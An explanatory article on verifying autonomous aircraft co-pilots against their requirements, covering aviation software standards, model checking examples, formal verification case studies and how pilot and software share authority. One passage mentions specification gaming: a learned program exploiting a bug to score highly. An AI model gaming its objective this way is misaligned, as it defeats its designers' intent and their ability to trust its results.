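# Verifying that an autonomous aircraft co-pilot meets its requirements

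## What an autonomous co-pilot is and what it means to verify one

An autonomous co-pilot is software that performs tasks of an aircraft's second pilot and shares decisions with the human pilot in command, who has final authority over the flight. It might monitor the instruments, diagnose a fault, propose a diversion, answer the radio or fly the aircraft for a while. Verifying such a system means showing that it meets its requirements, including those about what it must never do. This is harder than verifying earlier cockpit automation, partly because the co-pilot performs a wider range of tasks and partly because some of its software may have learned its behaviour from data.

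Airliners today fly with two pilots. According to *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA by Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), the pilot flying controls the aircraft, while the pilot monitoring watches the displays, talks to air traffic control and assists. They can swap roles at any time, so each must be able to do both jobs. They cooperate through crew resource management, a trained practice of communicating, dividing tasks and cross-checking one another. Alves and colleagues think that second opinions may be the main reason for having two pilots. An autonomous co-pilot would therefore have to question doubtful commands and explain why.

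John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International and a co-author of the NASA report, describes the typical case on a long flight: one pilot sleeps while the other flies with help from "the box". In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, he writes that the box has to resemble a human co-pilot more than an autopilot. The duties he lists include radio calls, weather and rerouting, flaps and landing gear, taxiing, and talking to the cabin crew in an evacuation. Existing automation performs individual tasks and the pilot coordinates them into a safe flight, but an autonomous co-pilot would have to do some of that coordination.

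### Who notices, who decides, who acts

Manufacturers use "autonomous" for quite different machines. We can distinguish them by asking who notices that something needs doing, who decides what to do, and who moves the controls.

With an autopilot, the pilot notices bad weather ahead, decides to go round it and enters a heading, and the autopilot steers. An emergency automatic landing system does the noticing, deciding and steering, but only after the pilots have stopped responding or somebody has pressed the button that activates it. An aircraft without a pilot does all three from the start of the flight, perhaps with a supervisor on the ground.

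| System | Who notices | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Pilot | Pilot | Software, within the pilot's settings |
| Emergency automatic landing | Software, or a passenger who presses a button | Software | Software |
| Autonomous co-pilot | Pilot and software, each checking the other | Both propose; the pilot in command has the last word | Either, by agreement |
| Aircraft without a pilot | Software | Software, within goals that people set | Software |

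The division of labour between an autonomous co-pilot and the human pilot can change several times an hour during a flight. The co-pilot's requirements are therefore partly about how the two work together, and they rest on assumptions about what the human is doing.

### Products and trials in 2026

The Merlin Pilot, from the American company Merlin, is probably the closest thing to an autonomous co-pilot now flying. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, from May 2026, describes a test flight over Rhode Island in a Cessna Caravan, a small turboprop. A language model listened to a mock air traffic controller and answered in a synthetic voice. The test pilot, hands off the controls, approved the new course by saying "Authorize", and the software turned the aircraft. *Merlin Completes Autonomous Landing At EAA AirVenture Oshkosh* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the system landed a plane at the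 Oshkosh air show in July.

The more important step for verification came in August. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that New Zealand's civil aviation authority completed a review of two parts of the system: the computer that directs the flight path, and the communication system that turns spoken headings, altitudes and speeds into commands for it. The reviewers examined whether Merlin had tested and verified this software against its requirements. Final certification is still to come. The communication system uses machine learning to process language. Merlin (2026) states that the company and the regulator have agreed what evidence would show that this part is safe, but that agreement does not mean the evidence has been produced. Merlin's announcement mentions no machine learning in the flight control computer.

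Merlin's chief executive told CNN that the aim is to put AI "alongside human pilots". The New Zealand programme nonetheless aims at autonomous operation from take-off to touchdown. In November, *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations* (Ryan, 2026) reported plans for a $500,000 demonstration of uncrewed medical evacuation in Morocco. The same product can evidently move from one row of the table to another, and evidence gathered with a pilot aboard would not automatically apply to flights without one.

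Garmin Autoland, the emergency landing system, is much further along. It was first certified in May 2020, and more than 2,500 aircraft carried it by October 2026, according to Garmin figures in AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*. In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart approved it for a Pilatus turboprop (AVweb, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*), and the FAA certified it for the Epic E1000 AX (AVweb, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*). Once active, the software compares airports by runway length, distance, terrain, weather and remaining fuel, flies to one, lands and shuts down the engine. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, notes only one recorded activation in a real emergency. None of these reports mentions a learned component, but the system may still have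 one.

In Embraer's automatic take-off, the pilots set take-off thrust and keep the aircraft straight on the runway, and the software then raises the nose and controls pitch and bank in the initial climb. This limited role places it with the autopilot in the table. The FAA proposed special conditions for it in October 2026 because the existing rules presume that a human raises the nose, and so allow for differences in pilot technique. AVweb's *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System* explains that the proposal would instead account for deviations caused by sensor accuracy and system tolerances. After an engine failure the take-off distance could not exceed the published figure, and with both engines running the system could not lengthen it by more than 1%.

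On 30 November Embraer announced that Brazil's regulator had certified its automatic take-off system. The Rio Times' *Embraer Wins Approval for Automatic Takeoff* (2026) cautioned that Embraer's release was then the only account of the approval and gave no date for entry into service. An Embraer executive had earlier called it "an automatic system, not an autonomous system" in FlightGlobal's *Embraer underlines safety aspects of automatic rotation and take-off system*. He said engineers had optimised a new control law, a formula that converts measurements into control movements, over thousands of simulated take-offs. Engineers can tune a formula this way without machine learning, which Embraer does not mention. After a single failure the system disengages and the pilots take over.

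DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its ALIAS programme more than a decade ago to build a removable kit that would automate existing aircraft. The helicopter maker Sikorsky developed its MATRIX system under the programme, and an uncrewed Black Hawk first flew with it in 2022. In March 2026 the U.S. Army (2026) took delivery of a Black Hawk that can fly with or without a pilot, with months of testing to follow. The Army likened MATRIX to a "digital co-pilot". Operators enter mission goals on a tablet and the software generates the flight plan, according to *When Autonomy Flies the Mission* (2026), published by Sikorsky's parent company, Lockheed Martin. The software therefore decides more than the term "co-pilot" suggests. The best evidence on whether MATRIX uses machine learning is old and comes from its maker. In AIN's *Sikorsky Looks To Future with Matrix* (2022), a Sikorsky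 director said that MATRIX does not rely on machine learning for critical flight decisions, which leaves open the possibility that it does for less critical tasks.

### Three parts of one imagined co-pilot

A real co-pilot would probably combine conventional software, which programmers write from requirements, with learned components, whose behaviour developers fit to data or rewards. A learned component is usually a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets using examples. A hypothetical co-pilot might have the following parts.

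- **Sensor selection.** The aircraft carries several sensors that estimate its position. A rule compares them and selects the one whose reading the rest of the software will use. Programmers wrote the rule, and an engineer can read it line by line.
- **Runway detection.** On approach, a neural network takes in a camera image and outputs where the runway lies in it. Its developers trained it on labelled pictures of runways.
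- **Radio interpretation.** A speech model listens to air traffic control and turns "descend and maintain four thousand" into a target altitude, which the pilot confirms before the aircraft moves. Merlin's communication system is the real counterpart.

These parts fail in different ways. The selection rule could contain a programming error. The runway network could be programmed correctly and still mark a taxiway as the runway, because wet tarmac at dusk looked like something in its training images. The speech model could output a plausible altitude that the controller gave to a different aircraft.

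### What there is to verify

A requirement is a statement of what the system must do or must never do. Alves and colleagues give the example that landing gear should be up when the aircraft is more than 5,000 feet above the ground or faster than 250 knots, except in emergencies. Most of this rule is easy to check against a flight recording, but the emergency exception isn't easy to check until somebody defines an emergency in terms of things the software can measure.

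The specification is the set of requirements together with the assumptions under which they must hold. For sensor selection, one assumption might be that no more than one sensor fails at a time. For a learned component, many of the assumptions belong to its operational design domain, the declared conditions under which its developers intend it to work. The runway network's domain might be paved runways seen in daylight, from within three miles, through a clean lens, in which case its requirements do not apply at night. A network does not automatically warn that the flight has left its domain, so a person or another part of the aircraft has to recognise this.

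Verification means showing that the system satisfies its specification. Validation means showing that the specification expresses what people want.

Engineers can verify a system by test or by proof. In a test, they run the system on chosen inputs and compare the results with the requirements. If the selection rule handles 10,000 combinations of sensor readings correctly, they know it works for those 10,000 and have some reason to expect it to work for others. A proof is a mathematical argument that covers every case the assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought to test. But it applies to a mathematical description of the system, so if the description is wrong or an assumption fails, the aircraft can still be in danger even though the proof is valid.

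Rushby uses a rough calculation to show why testing alone is not enough. Under FAA guidance, no catastrophic failure should occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type, which he puts at about a billion flight hours. A test programme might manage 100,000. If those hours pass without a failure, Rushby puts the chance of another 100,000 failure-free hours at about 50%, and the chance of a billion at practically zero. A simple model gives similar figures. It treats each hour as an independent trial and assumes that, before testing, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* hours without failure, the probability of *m* more is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). When *n* is 100,000, this is about one half for another 100,000 hours and about one in 10,000 for another billion.

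In practice, everyone starts with some opinion of the software. Developers examine designs and code to give that opinion a better basis, and the certification standards for flight software organise this work. But this examination needs something to compare the software with, and Rushby objects that learned components come with training data and no explicit requirements. Developers can write a requirement for the runway network as a whole, such as a maximum error in the runway's position. They lack the chain of smaller requirements that would explain, part by part, why the network meets it.

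### A co-pilot that obeys every rule

Suppose that the specification for the imagined co-pilot contains these requirements:

1. The co-pilot never uses a position sensor that disagrees with all the others.
2. If no two sensors agree, it declares the position invalid.
3. When the position is invalid, it sounds an alarm and disengages within one second.

All three requirements look sensible. The last copies existing aircraft automation, which Alves and colleagues note disconnects when it detects conditions beyond its certified capability. Suppose engineers have also proved that the software meets all three requirements in every case.

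The pilot in command, alone in the cockpit, smells smoke, tells the co-pilot to hold course, and leaves the seat with a fire extinguisher. The fire damages some wiring, and the position sensors begin to give conflicting readings. Within a second, the co-pilot sounds its alarm and releases the controls, which satisfies every requirement but leaves nobody flying the aircraft.

A human second pilot would have kept the wings level, which requires no knowledge of position. Verification could not have caught the mistake, because it takes the specification as given and the software matched it. The fault was an unwritten assumption that a pilot would be free to take the controls when the software gave them up. Finding it is a job for validation, which means showing the rules to pilots, simulating difficult flights and asking whether anyone would want the software to behave this way. Alves and colleagues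 see no way to validate the dialogue between pilot and software other than simulation, experiment and experience.

The obvious fix is to add a rule that the co-pilot may not give up control until the pilot has accepted it. This rule is good and easy to check, but it means the software must sometimes keep flying in conditions for which nobody has shown it to be safe. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447. Alves and colleagues write that without airspeed, there was no safe way to fly the aircraft in high cruise. The recommended procedure was to hold pitch and thrust constant. Software could do the same, but no one could certify the result as safe. A proof cannot settle whether the software should try, because that depends on what people want.

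The one real activation of Autoland is a milder example. In December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure near Denver, and air traffic control could not reach its two pilots. Autoland took over and landed safely. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* quotes the owner as saying that the pilots had put on their oxygen masks at once and stood ready to resume control if the system malfunctioned. Autoland can start by itself when it detects no pilot activity, which serves as a measurable proxy for a pilot who cannot fly. Engineers can verify that the software responds to inactivity. How well inactivity matches incapacity is a question for validation, which should include cases where conscious pilots leave the controls alone.

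Learned components can also meet a specification without doing what the designer intended. Developers often train them to maximise a numerical score, which acts as a kind of specification, and Alves and colleagues warn of a gap between that score and the designer's "informal but true intent". Their example is a game-playing program that exploits a bug to score highly.

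## How conventional flight software is shown to meet its requirements

The rule that selects the imagined co-pilot's position sensor is conventional software, and aviation has a long-established procedure for approving such software, described in two documents. ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the development of an aircraft and its systems until engineers assign a requirement to software. DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, covers the software from there. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* dates the original version to 1981 and the current one to 2011.

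Neither document is a law. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) recognises DO-178C as one acceptable way to satisfy the rules, and a manufacturer may propose another. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European regulator EASA, describes the guidance as objectives, activities that can achieve them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been achieved.

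### One requirement, from the aircraft to the code

Under ARP4754, engineers consider what would happen if each aircraft function failed. The crew can manage a loss of position if they know about it, but a position error that nobody notices could lead to the aircraft flying into a mountain. The sensor rule exists to prevent this error, and the requirement behind it becomes more exact at each level (the figures here are invented).

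| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | The aircraft shall not steer by a wrong position without the crew knowing. |
| System | Three independent sensors shall supply positions. The co-pilot shall use a position only if a second sensor supports it. |
| High-level software requirement | The software shall never select a sensor that differs from both others by more than 0.3 nautical miles. It shall select a sensor if any two agree to within that distance, and otherwise declare the position invalid. |
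| Low-level software requirement | Compute the distances d12, d13 and d23 between the sensors. If d12 or d13 is at most 0.3, select sensor 1. Otherwise, if d23 is at most 0.3, select sensor 2. Otherwise output "invalid". |
| Code | `if d12 <= 0.3 or d13 <= 0.3 then source := 1;` and so on |
| Test | Put sensors 1 and 3 in the same place and sensor 2 five miles away. Expect sensor 1. |

A high-level requirement describes what the software does as seen from outside. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without asking for more information. At each step, reviewers check that the lower level complies with the one above.

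As developers refine requirements, they add some details that no higher-level requirement contains. For example, the rule selects sensor 1 when all three sensors agree. DO-178C calls such a detail a derived requirement, and developers must report it to the safety engineers, who may know of a reason not to use sensor 1.

Developers also maintain traceability, which means keeping records that link each requirement to the ones above and below it, to the code and to the tests. Goodloe writes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that engineers must demonstrate traceability back to the original requirements and safety analyses at every step of refinement. Developers can follow the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and up to find code that no requirement calls for.

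But a link only records an engineer's claim that two things belong together. Suppose someone had written "and" instead of "or" in the low-level requirement. The software would then declare the position invalid when sensors 1 and 3 agreed and sensor 2 had failed, even though every link was still in place. A reviewer might notice the mistake, and the test in the table would catch it if the tester took the expected result from the high-level requirement.

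### How much checking a failure deserves

The amount of checking depends on the worst effect a failure could have. ARP4754 assigns an assurance level to each function and then to the software and hardware that carry it out. DO-178C sets how many objectives software must meet at each level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
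| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 | Decision |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

An unnoticed position error on an approach in cloud could destroy the aircraft, so the sensor rule would start at Level A. ARP4754 allows a lower level for some parts of a design if independent equipment would also have to fail for the accident to happen.

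DO-178C does not convert its assurance levels, including Level A, into failure rates. Rushby's calculation showed that no feasible test programme could demonstrate a rate as low as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Confidence in the levels rests mostly on experience. Goodloe calls civil aviation's safety record exemplary, which is good evidence for the process as a whole but makes it hard to tell which of the 71 objectives are worth the effort.

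The last column of the table needs some explanation. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Consider the first line of the sensor rule, which contains one decision made of two conditions, and these three tests:

1. Sensor 2 agrees with sensor 1, and sensor 3 does not.
2. Sensor 3 agrees with sensor 1, and sensor 2 does not.
3. Neither agrees with sensor 1.

Statement coverage requires tests that run every statement. Decision coverage also requires each decision to be true in one test and false in another, which tests 1 and 3 achieve here. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes all three tests. If the programmer had typed `d12` twice and left out `d13`, tests 1 and 3 would still pass, but test 2 would fail because the software would not check whether sensors 1 and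 3 agree.

Developers have to measure coverage while running tests written from the requirements. If a line never runs, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there. Coverage is a good check against unintended functions, but it can't reveal missing code. For example, if two sensors froze at the same old position, their readings would match and the rule would select one of them. No requirement in the table mentions the age of a reading, so no line of code would check it, and coverage wouldn't show the omission.

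### What a proof can replace

Testing also finds faults late. Brat reports in *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems* that 80–90% of faults enter between the requirements and the code, and that testing catches 96% of them, by which point a correction may require redesign. He attributes three quarters of the software's development cost to verification and validation.

Formal methods can start earlier, because they need only a mathematical description of the system and its requirements. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how developers can earn certification credit for them. According to *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, developers no longer have to justify them as an alternative method. DO-333 addresses three categories of formal methods, according to Military Embedded Systems. In deductive methods, an engineer guides a program through a proof. Model checking searches all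 the behaviours of a model. Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with ranges and works out what a program could do with any value in them. Brat describes a NASA tool of this last kind, IKOS, that examined 742 possible array errors in an open-source drone autopilot. It proved 694 impossible and left 48 as warnings for a person to review.

Under DO-333, engineers can replace a review with a proof. For example, they can prove that the low-level requirement for the sensor rule complies with the high-level one for every combination of distances, instead of reading both and judging. A proof can also replace tests of the code against low-level requirements. Because the proof covers every input, measuring how much code the tests exercised no longer makes sense, so the developer has to show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing extra.

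The supplement allows this credit only if the notation has an exact mathematical meaning, the method never reports a property as true when it might be false, and the developer justifies every assumption. The developer must still run some tests on the actual flight computer, because a proof about a program assumes the processor works correctly.

Cofer and Miller, in *DO 333 case studies*, applied all three categories to a flight guidance system to show what evidence each could supply. Their example was not a complete certification effort. The need to establish trust in the tools is a practical obstacle to such an effort. NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC* notes that formal tools have rarely gone through qualification, the process of justifying reliance on a tool's output, and describes a simulated qualification of the Kind 2 model checker.

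Brat's more basic complaint is that DO-333 gives credit for proofs without connecting them to specific risks, which he thinks could lead to misleading safety claims. For example, a developer might prove many properties but omit one that is critical to safety.

### How a model checker finds a fault

Suppose the imagined co-pilot has two modes. In Track, it follows a course using the selected position. In Level, it keeps the wings level, which requires no position. At each step the software reads whether the position is valid, whether the pilot has pressed the Track button, and whether the pilot has entered a new course. It then applies the first of these rules that fits and ignores the rest:

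1. If the pilot has pressed the button and the position is valid, switch to Track.
2. If the pilot has entered a new course, store it and stay in the current mode.
3. If the position was valid at the previous step and is invalid now, switch to Level.

If no rule applies, the mode does not change. The requirement is that the co-pilot is never in Track while the position is invalid.

Each state of this model consists of the mode and whether the position is valid, so there are at most four states. The software starts in Level with an invalid position. From that state, the model checker tries all eight combinations of the three inputs and records each resulting state. It repeats this from each new state until it reaches one that breaks the requirement or runs out of new states.

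From the start it reaches Level with a valid position and Track with a valid position. From Level with a valid position it finds nothing new. From Track with a valid position it reaches the forbidden state, and it returns the path there as a counterexample:

| Step | What happens | Rule applied | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software starts | None | Level, position invalid |
| 1 | Position becomes valid; pilot presses the Track button | 1 | Track, position valid |
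| 2 | Position becomes invalid; pilot enters a new course | 2 | Track, position invalid |

The software handled the new course but not the failure, and it doesn't handle the failure later either. At step 3, rule 3 no longer applies because the position was already invalid at step 2. The co-pilot therefore keeps steering by a position that the software has marked as invalid.

Moving rule 3 to the top of the list fixes this. The model checker then finds three reachable states, tries eight combinations of inputs from each, and never reaches the forbidden state. Those 24 cases prove that the model meets the requirement. With this change, however, the software drops a course that the pilot enters at the moment of the failure.

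Ordinary testing could easily have missed the original fault, because testing each rule separately could run every line, and even reach full MC/DC, without ever combining a new course with a position failure.

A finite model has a set of states *S*, a subset *S₀* of initial states, and a relation → that holds between two states when the second can follow the first. The model meets a requirement that something bad never happens if no chain *s₀* → *s₁* → … → *sₙ* that starts in *S₀* ends in a bad state. For a requirement that something good eventually happens, the checker also looks for loops in which the software could run forever without the good thing happening.

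*Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (Humphrey and Muñoz, 2024) points out that a counterexample may come from a mistake in the requirement or the model as well as from a flaw in the design. The search may also fail to finish. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of conceivable states, so thirty of them give more than a billion. Many tools therefore use formulas to describe large sets of states and handle each set at once, but a model can be too large even for these tools.

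### Proving 281 "shall" statements

Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl (2003) tried the method on a model of industrial size in *Proving the Shalls*. A flight guidance system compares the aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired ones and computes pitch and roll commands. The team, from Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, modelled the system's mode logic, which determines which modes may issue those commands. They built the model to be representative of a fielded product, although it did not describe an actual one. It had 41 inputs and 16 small state machines, and filled about 160 pages.

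The team started from requirements in English, each containing the word "shall", and translated them by hand into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Most translations took a few minutes. A program translated the model for the model checker. The first attempts to check the model failed on most properties because a few inputs, such as altitude, had too many possible values. The team replaced comparisons involving these numbers with yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the aircraft was above a certain altitude. That took a few hours, and the model checker could then check all 281 properties in less than an hour on a desktop processor of the time.

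The checker found errors that simulation had not. One requirement was that pressing the heading switch shall select heading mode if that mode is not already selected. The checker found two cases that violated it. In one, another event at the same instant took precedence over the switch. In the other, the pilot pressed the switch while that side of the system was only a backup. The team decided that the behaviour was right and the requirement was wrong.

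Other counterexamples were more serious, showing that two modes could be active together, or none when one had to be. One class of errors came from inputs that arrived simultaneously, as in the small example above. Twenty-one inputs could change in a single step, which gives over two million combinations even if each input has only two values. The team ranked the events by priority, with up to eleven ranks, and ran the checks again. Miller and colleagues write that without formal verification they could never have convinced themselves that the safety properties still held.

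They also used a theorem prover, a tool for deductive proofs, to look for pilot inputs that the system ignores. They found a switch that does nothing when the aircraft is flying too fast and the guidance cues are already on the display. This may well be sensible, but a pilot who doesn't know about it could misread the situation. Some of these proofs took days to construct, compared with minutes for the model checker. A graduate student with no avionics experience did most of the proofs.

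The longer journal version by Miller, Tribble and colleagues, also called *Proving the Shalls*, reports that building the model took the most effort. It took several weeks, even though they knew the subject well. Their argument that the method saves at least as much effort as it requires assumes that developers would build such a model anyway.

### An aircraft model without requirements

In *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) checked a system that others had built, whereas in the flight guidance study the people who wrote the model also checked it. The system, NASA's Transport Class Model, simulates a mid-size airliner with two engines and consists of about 5,700 blocks in the modelling language Simulink and several thousand lines of code. It had no written requirements because nobody had intended it for a real aircraft, so the team collected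 them from federal regulations and training manuals for Boeing 737 pilots. They began with 88 requirements for guidance, navigation and control, and ended with 20 properties of the guidance system.

Much of the work was deciding what the requirements meant. One requirement was that the guidance shall be capable of climbing at a defined rate, limited by engine performance and airspeed. This could mean either that the aircraft always climbs on command, but no faster than the engines allow, or that it has to climb only when the commanded rate is within the limits. The team chose the first reading with help from its aerospace expert.

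The model checker could not prove this property directly, and for six of the 20 properties it found no answer within a limit of five hours. The team therefore divided each of these into smaller properties of individual components and proved that together they imply the original. For the climb they used four:

- The flight-path control engages when the pilot has selected its mode and is not moving the stick.
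- The altitude control does not engage unless the pilot has selected *its* mode.
- When it is not engaged, the altitude control issues no commands.
- When it is engaged, the flight-path control commands the nose towards the desired path.

So only the flight-path control is acting, and it acts in the right direction. The final step uses each component's guarantee as an assumption. An assumption paired with a guarantee is called a contract.

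Brat later reported that the checker proved ten properties directly and six by this division. One more required a search of limited depth combined with testing. The remaining three concerned functions missing from the model, such as spoilers.

These proofs apply to a corrected model. In the original, the altitude controller produced output while switched off, and the pilot's manual inputs did not override the autopilot in all three axes. A bank angle limit that should have been adjustable was a fixed number. The first two faults arose because the model was incomplete, and the team added the missing logic before proving anything about it.

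The study took about three person-months, of which running the verification took only 0.2. Most of the effort went into finding the properties, expressing them in terms of the model's signals, and writing down assumptions about the physical aircraft.

### A flight plan that never started

The ICAROUS study examines decisions closest to those an autonomous co-pilot would make. ICAROUS is NASA's prototype software for uncrewed aircraft, and its Cognition component decides what the aircraft should do next. Cognition contains handlers for take-off, starting the flight plan and landing. Each has a condition that triggers it, and the handler with the highest priority runs. The developers already knew that the flight-plan handler did not start after take-off as it should, and had added code to run it manually.

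Humphrey and Muñoz modelled Cognition, the guidance component and the simulator by hand. They fixed the flight plan at six waypoints and let the aircraft take between one and three steps to reach each. Simulating the model revealed a fault, and the model checker returned paths that helped to explain it. After take-off, nothing set the variable that would have triggered the flight-plan handler, so the software looped without starting it. Once this was repaired, the handler started but set the same flight plan repeatedly. After a second repair, the landing handler could interrupt the flight-plan handler without letting it shut down properly.

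With the corrections added and the manual workaround removed, an experimental version of the real code passed 43 of the 44 tests in the developers' suite. The failed test involved the component that monitors other aircraft, which was not in the model. Although the model was small, the checker could not finish checking a requirement that named all the waypoints. It could confirm that the aircraft reached the last two in order.

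### What the method takes for granted

Turning aircraft requirements into tested code assumes that engineers can refine each requirement until it specifies what the code must do. Goodloe calls the result an actionable specification. In his formulation, if a condition *ψ* is true when the program starts, the program finishes with a condition *φ* true. Engineers who can write *φ* down can also tell when the software has misbehaved.

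The objection is that some requirements lose part of their meaning when they are refined into lower-level ones. In the Transport Class Model, the requirement to climb became a requirement to command the nose in the right direction, and the assumption that the aircraft would then climb rested on expert judgement. That seems safe enough for a climb. It is much less obvious what should replace a requirement that the co-pilot question a doubtful command, and reviewers would have little except their own opinion to check the replacement against. Goodloe thinks that nobody currently knows how to write an actionable specification for recognising objects in images.

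The procedure also assumes that each line of code has a stated purpose, so reviewers can look for lines without one. This is a reasonable defence against forgotten or unauthorised functions, but lines that each have a good purpose can still combine badly. Every rule in the two-mode example traces to something the pilot or the designer wanted, and the danger came from the order of the rules. The handlers in ICAROUS had clear purposes too. Compilers can generate machine instructions that don't correspond to any line the programmer wrote, and at Level A, DO-178C requires developers to verify those as well.

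A proof about a model applies to the implementation only if the two match. Automatic translation helps, and Miller and colleagues used it between their model and the checker. Some tools analyse the program code itself. Humphrey and Muñoz had to write their model by hand, and they kept its names and structure close to the code so that people could compare the two. They modelled ICAROUS running with its simulator, where the components take turns. On board an aircraft, however, the components run at the same time and exchange messages, and the order in which they act can vary. The model leaves out some orders that occasionally make the developers' tests fail.

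## What the co-pilot must do and what it may assume of the human pilot

Miller and colleagues had a list of English requirements for their flight guidance system, and the team that checked NASA's Transport Class Model could assemble one from regulations and training manuals. Nobody has such a list for an airliner's second pilot. Instead of writing one, aviation authorities license human pilots, who must train, log hours and pass tests in which an examiner watches them handle a sample of normal and abnormal situations.

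Examiners can test a human pilot on a sample of situations because people apply what they know from one situation to another. An examiner who sees a candidate deal sensibly with an engine failure and a dead radio can expect the candidate to respond sensibly to smoke in the cabin. Software could pass both tests and contain nothing about smoke. Even if authorities licensed software, the examiner would still need to know what to expect of it.

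Alves and colleagues point out that much of a pilot's knowledge is tacit, meaning pilots can use it without being able to state it. Developers could try to give software comparable abilities by programming explicit requirements, by training it on the behaviour of human pilots, or by building a model of a complete flight from which it plans its own actions. Alves and colleagues suspect that explicit requirements, and especially machine learning, would be brittle in unforeseen circumstances. A trained program learns only the emergency procedures it has seen. Whichever approach developers choose, they cannot verify the result without some statement of what a good co-pilot does.

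### Asking a pilot what pilots do

To get such a statement, the Honeywell members of the team interviewed a consulting pilot with experience of two-pilot corporate jets. They used cognitive work analysis, which maps a job's goals and constraints without fixing the order of the steps. The pilot first listed activities for each phase of flight. The team then went through cruise, approach and an emergency landing in detail, recording what triggers each task, what information it needs, what it produces and how pilots currently do it.

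In the approach scenario, for example, the aircraft is descending towards Phoenix when air traffic control changes the runway. The pilots have to acknowledge the change, find the chart for the new runway and enter the new approach in the flight management system. Each task has a clear trigger and a result that somebody can check. Alves and colleagues found that pilots could often describe their tasks this way.

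But the pilot's list also includes "construct mental picture of traffic", which produces nothing that a tester could compare with a requirement. Other tasks depend on thresholds that pilots don't think of as numbers. For example, a steady loss of airspeed may mean ice is forming on the wings, but the amount of loss that calls for action depends on the aircraft. A pilot experienced with that type of aircraft will probably notice the loss sooner than a novice. The team also found that some cockpit operations are undocumented, and decided that capturing every task was beyond the project. The tasks they collected, from one pilot and three phases of flight, are a useful sample but fall far short of a specification.

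### Requirements that come from working as a crew

A list of tasks doesn't cover how the pilots work together. Requirements for that can come from crew resource management, which Rushby traces to the 1978 crash of United flight 173 at Portland. One of its principles is that somebody must always be flying the aircraft. Human pilots hand over control by saying "your airplane" and "my airplane", and software could follow the same protocol. The corresponding requirement is that at every moment either the co-pilot or the human has accepted responsibility for flying, which is easy to check.

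Alves and colleagues add that the co-pilot should give a reason for any action the pilot did not command, and always show which role it is in. It must also handle cases where the pilot is working from a different edition of the procedures. An airline might load a revised checklist into the aircraft before the pilot has heard of it, or the pilot might know of a change that the software lacks. They do not decide whether the software should then defer to the pilot, but it may have to tell the pilot about the new instructions if the change is safety-related.

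Persuading a pilot is harder than informing one. In the crash of Air India flight 855 in 1978, the pilot flying held to a wrong assessment despite the crew's attempts to correct it. Rushby concludes that the co-pilot needs a model of what the pilot believes, so that it can identify the wrong belief and find an explanation that addresses it. He also cites Qantas flight 32, in 2010, as a reminder that the human is sometimes right and the software should take advice. Developers can require the co-pilot to repeat a warning and show its evidence, but they can't require it to persist only when the pilot is mistaken, because no sensor measures whether the pilot is mistaken.

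Alves and colleagues base the requirement they call "never give up" on cases like the cockpit fire described earlier. Their more extreme example is United flight 232, which lost all its hydraulics in 1989. The pilots steered by varying engine thrust. Software might do the same with a controller that adapts to the damaged aircraft, but nobody could certify such a controller as safe.

Alves and colleagues would relax the certification requirements for such situations. Air traffic control would treat the aircraft as if its pilot had declared an emergency, and the co-pilot would try to land as soon as possible. They warn that developers might use the relaxed standard to avoid work on difficult cases that still need full certification, and that the software might enter its emergency mode when nothing is wrong. Developers therefore need strong evidence that the condition for entering the mode is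 correct, even though they cannot get equally strong evidence for the flying that follows.

### Duties written as properties

Alves and colleagues wrote sample requirements in a restricted form of English. Each requirement constrains an observable property of the system in a given state or after a given event. "While" introduces a state, "where" a configuration, "when" a normal event and "if" an abnormal one. The restricted form should let a program translate the sentences into logic.

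Their most developed example concerns speed brakes, surfaces that a pilot raises to lose speed or height. With the human flying and the co-pilot monitoring, the requirements are roughly these:

| Situation | What the co-pilot does |
|---|---|
| Speed brakes are appropriate, and the designers want the co-pilot to take the initiative | Asks the pilot, then deploys them after confirmation |
| Speed brakes are appropriate, and the designers want it to wait for orders | Deploys them on command and reports that it has done so |
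| The pilot commands them when they are inappropriate | Does not deploy them, and explains why |

The exercise exposes a conflict that would have been easier to miss in ordinary prose. In the last case, the message to the pilot includes the question "Are you sure you wanted the speed brakes to be deployed?" This suggests that the pilot may insist, but the matching control requirement forbids deployment, with no exceptions. Nobody has decided whether the pilot can overrule the software. Alves and colleagues say that the answer depends on how much authority the designers give the software.

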